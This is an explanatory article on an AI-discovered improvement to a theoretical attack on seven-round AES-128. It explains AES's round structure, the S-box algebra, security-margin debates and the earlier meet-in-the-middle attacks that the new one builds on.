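# Claude Mythos Preview's improved attack on seven-round AES-128

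## What is AES-128, and what was found about it?

On 28 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced an improved attack on AES-128 weakened to seven of its ten rounds, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is the most widely used symmetric cipher, and AES-128 is the version with the shortest key. By the usual count, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind, but it still requires far more resources than anyone has. It does not work on the full cipher, and Aumasson, a cryptographer outside the company, saw "no threat to AES" in it (*LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, 2026).

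Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model made by Anthropic, found the attack. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it was the company's most capable at writing code and at carrying out long, many-step tasks by itself (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic held it back from general release and offered a restricted preview to the organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software.

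*Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, two researchers at the company, describes the method in full. The attack depends on how one component of AES, the S-box, is built.

### A block cipher and its key

AES-128 is a block cipher that uses a secret key to turn a 128-bit (16-byte) input block, the plaintext, into an output block of the same length, the ciphertext. Anyone with the key can reverse the process. The cipher is called symmetric because sender and receiver hold the same key. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) defines a block cipher as "a family of permutations of blocks", which means that each key pairs every possible input block with a different output block.

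In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for candidate ciphers, and in 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. According to Daemen and Rijmen (2003), in *Note on naming*, Rijndael and AES differ only in the block and key lengths they allow. Rijndael accepts several block lengths, while AES fixes the block at 128 bits and permits keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. AES-128 has ten rounds, AES-192 has twelve and AES-256 has fourteen.

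A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings, so there are 2^128 keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The simplest attack on any cipher is exhaustive search. An attacker who has one plaintext and its ciphertext encrypts the plaintext under each key in turn until the right ciphertext comes out, then uses a second pair to rule out any wrong key that matched the first by chance. For AES-128, this takes up to 2^128 encryptions. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all, which is over 700 million times the age of the universe.

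Exhaustive search works against every block cipher, so researchers compare other attacks with it. Daemen and Rijmen call any more efficient attack a "shortcut attack". Even a shortcut attack that is far too slow to run, such as one that takes 2^110 encryptions, interests researchers because it reveals something about the cipher that exhaustive search does not.

### One round, step by step

Most of the arithmetic in AES is XOR ("exclusive or", written ⊕), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. In NIST's example, 01010111 ⊕ 10000011 = 11010100. Any string XORed with itself gives all zeros, so XORing the same key in a second time removes it, which makes XOR useful for encryption.

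It is useful to attackers too. Suppose a cipher adds the same unknown key byte k to two bytes x and y. Then (x ⊕ k) ⊕ (y ⊕ k) = x ⊕ y, so an attacker who sees only the two results can compute x ⊕ y without knowing k. Cryptographers call x ⊕ y the difference between the two values, and much of the work on AES consists of following differences through the cipher, because adding a key doesn't change them.

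AES arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a four-by-four grid, filling the first column from top to bottom, then the second, and so on. A round is one pass of four steps over this grid.

The S-box comes first. It is a fixed, public table with 256 entries that separately replaces each byte in the grid with another. All ten rounds use the same table for all sixteen positions.

Then comes the row shift. The top row stays where it is, the second row moves one place to the left, the third moves two and the fourth three, and bytes that fall off the left end come back on the right. With the bytes numbered 0 to 15 in the order in which they enter the grid, the effect is this:

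| Row | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 0, 4, 8, 12 |
| Second | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 5, 9, 13, 1 |
| Third | 2, 6, 10, 14 | 10, 14, 2, 6 |
| Fourth | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 15, 3, 7, 11 |

The first column now holds bytes 0, 5, 10 and 15, which were previously on a diagonal of the grid. Each new column has one byte from each old column. Daemen and Rijmen (2001) say in *Rijndael* that the purpose of the step is to spread the bytes this way.

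The next step, column mixing, replaces the four bytes of each column with four new ones, each of which depends on all four old bytes. If a column holds a, b, c and d from top to bottom, its new top byte is 2a ⊕ 3b ⊕ c ⊕ d, and the other three follow the same pattern with the multipliers rotated. The multiplication is of a special kind, also used in the S-box and explained below. Daemen and Rijmen chose the multipliers so that changing one byte of a column always changes all four output bytes, and changing two bytes changes at least three.

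Together, the row shift and the column mixing let every part of the block affect every other part within two rounds, which neither could do alone. If two plaintexts differ in a single byte, the mixing in the first round spreads the difference to all four bytes of a column. In the second round, the row shift moves those four bytes to four different columns and the mixing spreads the difference through each column, so all sixteen bytes differ.

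The round ends with the key addition, in which AES XORs a 16-byte round key into the grid. This is the only step that depends on the secret key. A routine called the key schedule expands the 128-bit key into eleven round keys, the first of which is the key itself. The routine is reversible by design, so an attacker who recovers any complete round key of AES-128 can compute the original key and all the other round keys.

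AES-128 has eleven round keys for ten rounds because it adds one before the first round begins. Daemen and Rijmen explained in their 1999 proposal for the cipher that any step before the first key addition adds no security, because an attacker who knows the plaintext can compute it. Without the extra key, this would apply to the first S-box step.

The last round is also irregular, since it has no column mixing. The designers left it out to make encryption and decryption more similar in structure, and held that this makes the cipher neither stronger nor weaker. A rough argument for their view is that mixing the columns and then adding the round key gives the same result as adding a suitably altered round key and then mixing the columns. If the last round did mix, the mixing could therefore be treated as coming after the final key, where anyone could undo it. Nasr and Carlini use the same rewriting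 inside the cipher to replace four unknown key bytes with one. Their seven-round version of AES keeps the extra key at the start and omits column mixing in round seven.

### How the S-box works

The S-box is the only non-linear step in a round. A step is linear if applying it to x ⊕ y gives the same result as applying it to x and y separately and XORing the outputs. The row shift and the column mixing are both linear, and the key addition only XORs in a constant. If a cipher used only such steps, then however many rounds it had, every ciphertext bit would be an XOR of certain plaintext and key bits, and an attacker could find the key by solving simultaneous linear equations.

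AES therefore depends heavily on one table of 256 bytes, the S-box. The S-box follows a short formula that uses a number system called a finite field, whereas the tables in some other ciphers look essentially random.

A field is a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) under the usual rules of algebra. Fractions form a field, but whole numbers do not, since 1 divided by 2 is not a whole number. AES uses a field with 256 elements, one for each value a byte can take, written GF(2^8). Addition in this field is XOR. For multiplication, each byte stands for a polynomial whose coefficients are its eight bits, so 01100011 stands for x^6 + x^5 + x + 1. One multiplies the two polynomials, divides by the fixed polynomial x^8 + x^4 + x^3 + x + 1 and keeps the remainder, which always fits in a byte. Clock arithmetic similarly keeps the remainder after dividing by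 twelve.

AES multiplies bytes in a field so that division by every byte except zero is possible. Each of these bytes has exactly one inverse, and a byte times its inverse is 1. Multiplying bytes as ordinary numbers and wrapping round at 256 would not allow division by 2, because no byte times 2 would give 1.

The S-box transforms a byte in two steps. It first replaces the byte with its inverse in the field, leaving zero unchanged because zero has no inverse. It then applies a fixed affine map, which is a linear map followed by the addition of a constant. Each output bit of the linear map is the XOR of five of the eight input bits. The constant is the byte 01100011, which is 99 in decimal and 63 in hexadecimal, a notation that writes a byte as two characters from 0 to 9 and a to f. Nasr and Carlini write the S-box as S(t) = L(t^−1) ⊕ 63, where L is the linear map.

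NIST gives the byte 53 (again in hexadecimal) as an example. Its inverse in the field is ca. The linear part turns ca into 8e, and 8e ⊕ 63 = ed, which matches the entry for 53 in the published table.

Daemen and Rijmen chose inversion mainly to resist two attacks. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker takes pairs of inputs with a chosen difference and looks for output differences that occur unusually often. In linear cryptanalysis, the attacker looks for an XOR of input bits that equals an XOR of output bits noticeably more or less than half the time. Inversion resists both very well. For any non-zero input difference to the S-box, each output difference results from at most 4 of the 256 possible inputs, a probability of 1 in 64. The designers expected the worst case for a random table to be between 1 in 32 and 1 in 16. The strongest linear correlation is 1/8, compared with about 1/4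 for a random table.

The designers proved that any pattern of differences running through four rounds must pass through at least 25 S-boxes with a non-zero difference. At 1 in 64 for each S-box, the probabilities multiply to about 1 in 2^150 for the whole pattern.

The designers knew that inversion has an extremely simple formula, which an attacker can sometimes exploit directly. They cited interpolation attacks, in which the attacker expresses the cipher as a polynomial and reconstructs it from enough pairs of inputs and outputs. They therefore added the affine map, which makes the combined S-box's formula complicated when written out in the field without changing the resistance to differential and linear cryptanalysis. They chose the map's constant so that the S-box never maps a byte to itself or to its complement, the byte with every bit flipped.

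Using a formula had another advantage. People might suspect that the author of a table of 256 arbitrary-looking bytes had hidden a weakness in it, but a short formula leaves little room to hide one. Daemen and Rijmen wrote that anyone who suspected a trapdoor could replace the S-box, and that an average one would probably still give enough protection against the two main attacks. The cipher therefore did not need the algebraic structure its designers chose. Covering inversion with an affine map did not remove that structure, because an attacker can still separate the S-box into its two stages, as the new attack does.

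### What the attacker can do, and how to count the cost

An attack is well defined only if we specify what the attacker can access. Most research on AES, including the seven-round attacks, assumes chosen plaintexts. The attacker can choose any blocks, have the defender encrypt them under a fixed key that the attacker doesn't know, and see the results, as many times as the attack requires. The attacker's goal is to recover the key.

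This assumption favors the attacker. Someone tapping a real connection sees ciphertexts and may know or guess some of the plaintexts, but can rarely choose them. Cryptographers assume the stronger attacker because a cipher that resists chosen-plaintext attacks also resists attackers with less access. Being able to choose plaintexts matters a lot because it lets the attacker submit structured sets of blocks, such as 256 plaintexts that take every possible value in one byte and agree in the other fifteen. Random traffic would almost never contain such a set.

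Researchers then state how much data, time and memory an attack needs. Data is the number of chosen plaintexts. Time is the attacker's own computing work, measured in AES encryptions. Many of an attack's operations are not whole encryptions, so Nasr and Carlini convert them by counting one encryption as 160 S-box lookups (sixteen bytes times ten rounds). An operation with five lookups therefore counts as 1/32 of an encryption. Memory is the storage the attack uses, measured in 128-bit blocks.

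An attacker can often reduce the time, memory or data an attack needs by using more of another. Storing a huge table of results in advance can save time later, and collecting more data may allow a smaller table. Saying that one attack is faster than another therefore means little unless both use the same amount of data or the difference is stated. The new attack and the 2013 attack that it improves both use 2^105 chosen plaintexts. The 2013 attack has a time of only 2^99, less than the number of blocks it needs encrypted, because the defender encrypts those blocks and the time figure doesn't include that work.

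Numbers of this size are easier to handle as powers of two, because you can multiply or divide them by adding or subtracting the exponents. Cryptographers call each factor of two a bit. An attack that is 3 bits faster takes one eighth of the work, and one that is 10 bits faster takes about a thousandth, since 2^10 is 1,024. Exponents can be fractional, and the gain of 200 to 800 times is between 7.6 and 9.7 bits.

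The attack needs 2^105 plaintexts of 16 (2^4) bytes each, or 2^109 bytes in total. A very fast connection might carry a terabyte, or about 2^40 bytes, per second, so the transfer would take about 2^69 seconds. A year has roughly 2^25 seconds, so that is about 2^44 years, or 18 trillion. The walkthrough *An improved attack on 7-round AES* does the same calculation without rounding the inputs and gives about 20 trillion years.

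## Why do cryptographers attack AES with fewer rounds?

Cryptographers publish attacks that would take trillions of years because nobody knows how to prove that a block cipher is secure. A proof would have to rule out every possible way of finding the key, including ways nobody has thought of yet. For some other kinds of cryptography, designers show that anyone who broke the system could also solve a famous mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers. People's long failure to solve that problem efficiently is then some evidence that the system is secure. AES has no such connection. Aumasson (2020) writes in *Too Much Crypto* that, for this reason, nobody can prove that attacks on AES won't get substantially better, though he thinks a practical attack is highly unlikely.

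The remaining evidence is a record of failed attempts to break the cipher. In *The Twofish Team's Final Comments on AES Selection*, Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (2000) wrote that the best anyone can say is "I can't break this algorithm, and all those other smart people can't either". They had designed Twofish, one of the four ciphers that lost to Rijndael in the final round of NIST's competition. This evidence is only as good as the effort behind it. A cipher with no published attacks may be one that few people have studied, which Aumasson calls the worst case.

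Mathematicians can prove narrower statements about AES. Daemen and Rijmen's four-round proof limits the probability of any single pattern of differences, but many patterns can begin and end with the same differences, and their probabilities add up. *New Techniques for Analyzing Differentials with Application to AES* (Dinur, 2025) bounds their sum. It proves that in eight-round AES, a given non-zero input difference leads to a given output difference with a probability within 2% of 1 in 2^128, about the same as in a random permutation. It also proves that after 40 rounds, the ciphertexts of any two plaintexts are almost impossible to tell from two random blocks. The previous result of this type, from 2021, needed 9,000 rounds.

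Both of Dinur's theorems assume that the round keys are independent, but AES-128 derives them all from one key. They also concern pairs of plaintexts, while the best attacks on AES compare larger sets. The theorems make some kinds of attack look unpromising but do not show that ten rounds are enough.

### Turning the question into a number

No one has been able to break ten-round AES since 2000, but this shows little about how close anyone has come. Attacks on fewer rounds give researchers figures they can compare and improve: how many rounds they can break and what resources they need to do it.

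AES is well suited to reduced-round study because its rounds are nearly identical, so a researcher can remove some without changing the rest of the design. A one-round version is very weak. Each further round makes the ciphertext depend on the plaintext and key in a more complicated way, and attacks require more work until they require more than exhaustive search.

In *Make AES great again!*, Keller (2018) gives two other reasons to study shortened ciphers. Attacks tend to improve, so a technique that works on five rounds today may later work on more. Designers also use shortened AES in other systems. The encryption scheme AEZ, for example, uses four-round AES, so an attack on four rounds could matter directly to its users.

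Researchers can also test their methods on short versions of AES by running them on a computer, which nobody can do for seven rounds. Keller's group ran its 2018 five-round attack against hundreds of random keys. The success rate rose from 24% to 100% when the number of chosen plaintexts doubled from 2^22 to 2^23, as the group had predicted.

A cipher's security margin is the number of rounds it uses minus the number that the best known attacks reach. The best known attacks on AES-128 reach seven of its ten rounds, so its margin is three rounds. Schneier and colleagues instead defined a "safety factor", the full number of rounds divided by the number broken. It is 1 for a broken cipher, 2 for a cipher broken up to half its rounds, and 10/7, or about 1.43, for AES-128 today.

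Cryptographers usually call a version of AES "broken" if there is a shortcut attack on it, however impractical, that needs less data than the full codebook, the complete list of all 2^128 plaintexts with their ciphertexts. An attacker who had the codebook could decrypt anything without the key. One method covers all ten rounds, but it saves less than a factor of four over exhaustive search, and most researchers, including Bardeh and Rijmen (2022) in *New Key-Recovery Attack on Reduced-Round AES*, put the record at seven.

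Aumasson points out that an attack on a shortened cipher is a negative result. The researchers wanted to break the whole cipher and could not, so they published an attack on fewer rounds. On this view, most such papers are good news for the designers, since they show that capable people spent a long time on the cipher and could break only a shortened version.

### The best attacks at five, six and seven rounds

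The table lists the leading attacks on AES-128 that came before Anthropic's. All of them recover key bytes in the single-key setting, where every encryption uses the same unknown key. (In the related-key setting, the attacker also gets encryptions under other keys that have a known relation to the first.)

| Rounds | Attack | Data | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Retracing boomerang (2020), fastest version | 2^15, adaptive | 2^16.5 | not stated |
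| 5 | Retracing boomerang (2020), low-data version | 2^9, adaptive | 2^23 | 2^9 |
| 5 | Mixture differentials (2018) | 2^21.5 | 2^21.5 | 2^21.5 |
| 6 | Partial sums with Fourier transform (2024) | 2^33 | about 2^37 | 2^32 |
| 7 | Impossible differentials (2021) | 2^104.9 | 2^110.9 | 2^71.9 |
| 7 | Meet-in-the-middle (2013) | 2^97 | 2^99 | 2^98 |

Most of the figures for five and six rounds come from Anthropic's *Mythos Preview's Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026), an edited account of the model's work that lists the records it had to beat. The figures for seven rounds come from Bardeh and Rijmen.

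"Adaptive" means that the attacker can choose each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones and can ask for decryptions as well as encryptions. A boomerang attack needs this because the attacker encrypts a pair of plaintexts, changes both ciphertexts in a chosen way, has the results decrypted and looks for a pattern in the new plaintexts. The 2018 attack needs only chosen plaintexts. According to Aumasson, it uses about three million of them and 46 mebibytes of memory. A laptop could run the computation for any of the five-round attacks in the table.

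The six-round record comes from *Partial Sums Meet FFT* (Dunkelman, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), which improved on a time that had stood since 2000. The paper puts the work at 2^46.4 additions, which Anthropic converts to roughly 2^37 encryptions. Anthropic's list also puts the data at 2^32 instead of 2^33. *Combining Partial Sums and FHT for the Fastest Known Attack* (Ghosh, 2025) described the 2024 attack as the fastest in October 2025, and it was still the record on Anthropic's list in July 2026.

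The fastest attack on seven rounds was the 2013 attack by Derbez, Fouque and Jean, in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*. The table lists a version of it that needs less data than the one Nasr and Carlini improved. The 2021 attack is several thousand times slower but needs far less memory.

Researchers have continued to publish on these short versions in 2026, often with aims other than speed. In *Polytopic Sieving*, Kölbl (2026) tried to use as little data as possible. His attack recovers a four-round key from three chosen plaintexts in 2^40 time, or from four plaintexts in less than 2^34 time. At five rounds it needs ten plaintexts, while an older method on Anthropic's list needs only eight but takes 2^64 time.

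In *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks*, Sun, List and Zhang consider an attacker who sees random plaintexts with their ciphertexts but cannot choose the plaintexts. The best earlier attack on AES-128 in this setting covered six rounds. Their attack covers seven, using 2^116.5 plaintexts and 2^118.1 time.

### Key recovery and distinguishers

The attacks in the table find the key. A distinguisher only lets the attacker tell whether a sealed box contains a random permutation or the cipher under a secret key. A good cipher should look random, so a distinguisher counts as a flaw even if it reveals neither the key nor any plaintext.

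The Square attack, which Daemen and Rijmen described in their proposal for the cipher, is an example of using a distinguisher to recover the key. The attacker encrypts 256 plaintexts that take every value in one byte and agree in the other fifteen. The S-box and the key addition only rearrange the 256 values of that byte, so each value occurs exactly once. Column mixing spreads this property to four bytes in the first round and to all sixteen in the second. In the third round, column mixing combines four such bytes into one, and the result no longer takes each value once. But the XOR of all 256 byte values is zero, so the XOR of the 256 results is also zero in every position, whatever the key. For a random permutation, this would happen in all sixteen bytes only once in 2^128 tries.

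Now suppose the cipher has a fourth round, without column mixing. The attacker guesses one byte of the last round key, uses it to undo the final S-box for one byte of each of the 256 ciphertexts, and XORs the results. A right guess always gives zero, while a wrong one gives zero about one time in 256. The attacker uses a second set of plaintexts to remove most of the surviving wrong guesses, then moves on to the next key byte. Researchers extend the attack to five and six rounds with more plaintexts and more guessed key bytes. The 2024 record attack descends from this method and arranges the sums so that the attacker can evaluate many guesses together.

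Most key-recovery attacks follow this plan. According to Bardeh and Rijmen, the impossible-differential and meet-in-the-middle attacks on seven rounds both use four-round distinguishers.

The best six-round distinguishers on Anthropic's list need 2^76.6 or more chosen texts, even though an attacker can find the whole six-round key with about 2^33 and then use it to tell the cipher from a random permutation. Researchers who look for distinguishers usually don't allow themselves to guess any part of the key, because they want to learn about the structure of the round itself.

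One of these distinguishers, from 2017, covers five rounds. The attacker encrypts a structured set of 2^32 plaintexts and counts the pairs of ciphertexts whose difference has a certain form. For five-round AES, the count is always a multiple of eight, while for a random permutation this happens only about an eighth of the time. At first, nobody could use this property directly to find a key. Researchers were still working on it in 2026, when Shin, Kim and colleagues published *Key-Recovery Attack on 5-Round AES with Multiple-of-8 Property*.

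Two groups reached seven rounds with distinguishers within a week of each other in May 2026. *Key-Independent Secret-Key Distinguisher for 7-Round AES* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for sets of four plaintexts whose differences follow a particular path through the cipher. This happens with probability 2^−250.4 in AES and 2^−253.4 in a random permutation, so it is eight times as likely in AES but extremely rare in both. The method needs 2^126.2 plaintexts, more than a quarter of the codebook, and gives the right answer about 78% of the time. *Related-Differential Distinguishers on up to 7 Rounds of AES* (Yan, Tan and Qi, 2026) presents another seven-round distinguisher that also needs less than the full codebook. These are the longest distinguishers of their kind, but they don't reduce the security margin because key recovery had already reached seven rounds.

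### The argument over ten rounds

Daemen and Rijmen based the number of rounds in AES on how many rounds known attacks could break. In their proposal, *The Rijndael Block Cipher*, they reported that they knew of no shortcut attack on more than six rounds with a 128-bit key, and they added four rounds as a margin.

AES's designers had two reasons for thinking that four extra rounds was a cautious margin. First, two rounds mix the whole block, so four more add one complete mixing at each end of the cipher. Second, attacks generally follow a pattern through part of the cipher and then gain one or two rounds by guessing key bytes. The Square attack, for example, uses a four-round pattern to attack six rounds. An attack of that type on ten rounds would need an eight-round pattern, twice as long.

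Not everyone was satisfied. Schneier and colleagues calculated safety factors for the five finalists in May 2000:

| Cipher | Safety factor |
|---|---|
| Serpent | 3.56 |
| Twofish | 2.67 |
| MARS | 1.90 |
| RC6 | 1.18 |
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 1.11 |

They wanted a factor of at least 2, as the cryptographer Lars Knudsen had recommended earlier. They said Rijndael would need 18 rounds to reach that and 24 to match Twofish's factor.

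Their figure for Rijndael was harsh because it compared a nine-round attack on the version with a 256-bit key with the ten rounds of the 128-bit version. The attack also needed encryptions under related keys. They explained that there were too few results on 128-bit keys to do better, and that they had treated every finalist this way. The best attack at the time on Rijndael with a 128-bit key reached seven rounds and needed almost the whole codebook. Counting only that attack gives a figure of 1.43, the same as today.

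They also admitted that the safety factor favours ciphers that few people have analysed. Rijndael was easier to start analysing because it was simple and resembled an earlier cipher, Square. Twofish was more complicated, and nearly all the published attacks on it came from its own designers.

NIST considered adding rounds but decided against it. Those who asked for more disagreed about how many to add and to which ciphers, and a change would have made much of the speed testing out of date. NIST judged the security margins of Rijndael and RC6 adequate and those of the other three finalists high.

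When Rijndael won the AES competition in October 2000, Schneier predicted that within five years someone would find an "academic" attack on it, one faster than trying every key but still too slow to use. He did not believe that anyone would ever read Rijndael traffic. Aumasson quotes the prediction and notes that nobody found an academic attack in that time.

Schneier returned to the subject in 2009, after new related-key attacks on AES-256. In *Another New AES Attack*, he proposed that a cipher should have two or three times as many rounds as attackers can break, and he suggested 16 rounds for AES-128. In the same post, he still advised people to use AES-128 as it stood, because it had more than enough margin for the foreseeable future.

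### Too many rounds?

In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson argues that AES and several other standard algorithms have more rounds than they need. He attributes this partly to incentives. Designers who enter a competition want above all to avoid a break during it, so they start with a generous number of rounds. Once an algorithm becomes a standard, nobody lowers the number, even after years of analysis show that it was too high, because the people qualified to propose a cut gain little from doing so.

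His argument also draws on the history of attacks, which he finds improved quickly in the first years after each algorithm appeared and much more slowly after that. He also thinks that cryptographers pay too much attention to differences between attacks that are impossible to carry out, since one that takes 2^200 operations is no more dangerous than one that takes 2^256.

Although he criticized large security margins, he proposed removing only one of AES-128's ten rounds, which would make it about 1.1 times faster. He proposed much larger cuts for the hash function SHA-3, from 24 rounds to 10, and the stream cipher ChaCha, from 20 to 8.

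Aumasson (2025) judged in *6 years after too much crypto* that the proposal had held up, since he saw no meaningful progress in attacks on AES. He also conceded that removing one round would bring no real benefit, because modern processors already run AES very fast.

The new attack does not refute him, because it covers only seven rounds, not nine. But it makes the slow progress he relies on less reassuring. The 2013 attack was the fastest on seven rounds for thirteen years, until the new one improved on it. A long period without improvement can mean that an attack is close to the best possible, or only that nobody has found the right idea.

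### What a count of rounds leaves out

The time needed to attack AES rises unevenly with each round. For the fastest attacks in the table, the sixth round multiplies the time by about 2^20 and the seventh by about 2^62. We can't extend this pattern to estimate the time for eight rounds, because another factor of 2^62 would give 2^161, while exhaustive search takes only 2^128. We know only that no published attack on eight rounds of AES-128 beats exhaustive search by a worthwhile amount.

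The margin also depends on how much data you allow the attacker. A 2018 attack on seven rounds needs only 2^30 chosen plaintexts, which someone could really collect, but it takes 2^146 time. That is longer than trying every AES-128 key, so it counts as an attack only on AES-192 and AES-256. If you ruled out attacks that need unrealistic amounts of data, the margin of AES-128 would be at least four rounds.

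The usual comparison with exhaustive search also leaves out memory. The 2013 attack in the table stores 2^98 blocks, or 2^102 bytes, which is about a billion times the capacity of all the hard drives shipped in 2016. Aumasson suggests asking what else the attacker could do with that much hardware. Exhaustive search divides easily among processors, and 2^28 of them, about 270 million, would finish in the time one processor needs for 2^100 encryptions. An attack that takes 2^100 time and a comparable amount of memory is therefore worse than exhaustive search in practice, although it counts as a break.

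Comparing different ciphers by their rounds is harder still. One round of AES changes the whole block, while one round of Twofish changes half of it, so six rounds of one are not equivalent to six rounds of the other. Even the number of rounds in a cipher can be unclear. MARS has 16 rounds that use the key and 16 that do not, so Schneier and colleagues had to invent a weighting to give it a safety factor.

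Finally, the security margin is counted in whole rounds, so it does not change when attacks on the same number of rounds get faster. In slides for a talk, also called *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson lists the best attack times for five-round AES as 2^45 in 1998, 2^35 in 2000, 2^24 in 2018 and 2^16 in 2019. Attacks on five rounds became about 500 million times faster in two decades without changing the security margin, and Claude Mythos Preview's faster attack on seven rounds did not change it either.

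## How did the earlier attacks on seven rounds work?

The 2013 attack that Claude Mythos Preview improved is a meet-in-the-middle attack. In the traditional form, the attacker guesses some key bytes, computes forward from the plaintext and backward from the ciphertext, and looks for a guess that makes the two results agree in the middle. Against AES, researchers instead use a large table covering rounds two to five. The attacker builds it in the offline phase, before getting any data from the target, by listing every result those rounds could produce from a particular set of inputs. In the online phase, the attacker guesses enough key bytes to strip rounds one, six and seven from real encryptions, then checks whether the result is in the table.

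When this method first appeared in 2008, the table had far more entries than AES-128 has keys. Papers in 2010 and 2013 made the table small enough to use.

### A table for four rounds

The Square attack encrypts sets of 256 blocks and uses only the XOR of the results. In 2000, the cryptographers Gilbert and Minier used similar sets but looked at the whole list of results. They followed one output byte through three rounds and found that nine unknown bytes determine all 256 of its values. This gave them an attack on seven rounds, but it was barely faster than exhaustive search.

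*A Meet-in-the-Middle Attack on 8-Round AES* (Demirci and Selçuk, 2008) extended the observation to four rounds, where 25 unknown bytes determine the list. Those bytes have 2^200 possible values, so rounds two to five can produce at most 2^200 of the 2^2048 possible lists of 256 bytes. A list that appears in the table therefore almost certainly came from four rounds of AES.

Without knowing the key, the attacker can track the differences between the 256 messages through every step except the S-box. To compute the difference that comes out of an S-box, the attacker needs both the input difference and the actual input byte for one of the messages. The 25 bytes are these input bytes, one for each S-box between the start and the chosen output byte.

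In round two, only one byte varies, and it takes every value once, both before and after its S-box. The attacker can therefore list the differences after the S-box without knowing any byte values. Column mixing then spreads the differences to four bytes, which pass through four S-boxes in round three. In round four, all sixteen bytes vary. In round five, only four of the bytes affect the chosen output byte. To follow the differences through these three rounds, the attacker needs to know 4 + 16 + 4 = 24 bytes. The 25th byte is the value of the output byte for one message, which turns the list of differences into a list of values.

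Demirci and Selçuk also got 25, by counting the constants in a formula for the output byte. The formula's four parts share some constants, which would bring the count to 37 if each repeat were included.

### Stripping the outer rounds

The attacker chooses the plaintexts, but the table describes blocks that enter round two. Each byte entering round two depends on four plaintext bytes on a diagonal of the grid and on four bytes of the key that AES adds before round one. An attacker who guesses these four key bytes can work out which 256 plaintexts will differ in only one byte on entering round two. The attacker asks for the encryption of 2^32 blocks that take all possible values on the diagonal and agree everywhere else, so that the right plaintexts are available for every guess.

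A fifth key byte, from the round key added at the end of round one, determines the order of the list. Without it, the attacker has the right 256 messages but doesn't know their order in the table's version of the list.

At the other end, the attacker guesses four bytes of the last round key and undoes round seven for four bytes of each ciphertext, which gives one column of the state at the end of round six. The attacker then reverses the column mixing, adds one more unknown key byte and reverses one S-box to get one byte of the output of round five. One key byte is enough for this step because the attacker can treat the round key as if it were added before the column mixing, as described earlier for the last round.

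The attacker therefore guesses ten key bytes, which have 2^80 possible values, and looks up a list for each guess. Nasr and Carlini count only nine for this attack because they leave out the byte that sets the order, although they later credit the 2010 attack with removing that byte.

If a list is in the table, the ten guessed bytes are almost certainly right. The attacker repeats the process for other output bytes to find most of the last round key, then tries all values of the few remaining bytes.

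### Why the table was useless against AES-128

The online phase of this attack needs only 2^32 chosen plaintexts and 2^80 guesses, far fewer than the 2^128 keys of AES-128. But the table has 2^200 entries, which is 2^72 times the number of keys, so an attacker could try every key long before finishing the table.

Demirci and Selçuk also described a compromise, in which the attacker stores only part of the table and repeats the online phase with new plaintexts until one of the lists is in the stored part. If the attacker keeps one in every 2^n entries and makes 4 × 2^n attempts, the chance of success is about 98%. Building the table then takes 2^(208−n) steps, and the search takes 2^(82+n).

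This works for AES-192, but no choice of n works for AES-128. Building the table takes fewer than 2^128 steps only if n is more than 80, and the search then takes more than 2^162 steps. Demirci and Selçuk therefore presented their method as an attack on seven rounds of AES-192 and on seven and eight rounds of AES-256.

Orhun Kara, who presented the paper, suggested a way to guess one fewer key byte. If the attacker XORs two of the partly decrypted bytes just before reversing the S-box of round six, the unknown key byte cancels out, and the search falls from 2^80 to 2^72. The table must then hold values that have passed through the same S-box, and computing them requires the 25th byte. As Derbez and Fouque explain in *Exhausting Demirci-Selçuk Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks against Reduced-Round AES*, the attacker can instead take the XOR on the other side of the S-box. This removes the 25th byte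 and makes the table 256 times smaller, but the attacker must still guess the key byte. Later attacks on AES-128 used the smaller table.

### Ignoring the order

In 2010, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir published two ideas that together made the method work against AES-128.

The earlier attacks first replaced the list with a multiset, which records how many times each value occurs but not where. The lists 7, 3, 7, 9 and 9, 7, 3, 7 have the same multiset: one 3, two 7s and one 9. One key byte sets the order of the list, and a wrong value for it only shuffles the list, leaving the multiset unchanged. The attacker therefore no longer needs to guess that byte, which divides the number of guesses by 256.

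Nasr and Carlini call this kind of value a fingerprint. The attacker computes it from the whole collection of bytes and looks it up in the table. A good fingerprint does not depend on what the attacker doesn't know, but still distinguishes right guesses from wrong ones. Multisets easily distinguish them, since Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir showed that two random functions have the same multiset with a probability below 2^−467.6. A multiset also takes up only 512 bits, a quarter of the size of an ordered list.

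### Waiting for the right pair

The second idea shrank the table. Of the 24 bytes that determine a list of differences, the sixteen in round four add the most to the table's size because they have 2^128 possible values. Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir found that these sixteen bytes have only 2^64 possible values if one of the 256 messages belongs to a special pair.

The two messages in such a pair differ in one byte entering round two, four bytes entering round three, all sixteen entering round four, four entering round five and one entering round six. Differences in AES normally spread, so they rarely shrink again in this way. Cryptographers call a pair that follows the whole pattern a right pair.

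A right pair is useful because if you know the differences that enter and leave an S-box, you can usually narrow its input down to a couple of values. According to Derbez and Fouque, 129 of every 256 combinations of differences are impossible, 126 allow two inputs, and one allows four, for an average of exactly one input per combination.

In a right pair, the sixteen byte differences entering the S-boxes of round four all come from four bytes of difference in round three, so they can take at most 2^32 values. The sixteen differences leaving these S-boxes must lead to only four bytes of difference in round five, so they can also take at most 2^32 values. This gives at most 2^64 combinations, each giving one set of sixteen bytes on average. The attacker can list all these sets offline without knowing anything about the key.

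The other eight bytes can still take any of 2^64 values, so there are 2^128 combinations. Each multiset occurs twice among them, because differences can be measured from either message of the pair. This leaves 2^127 entries.

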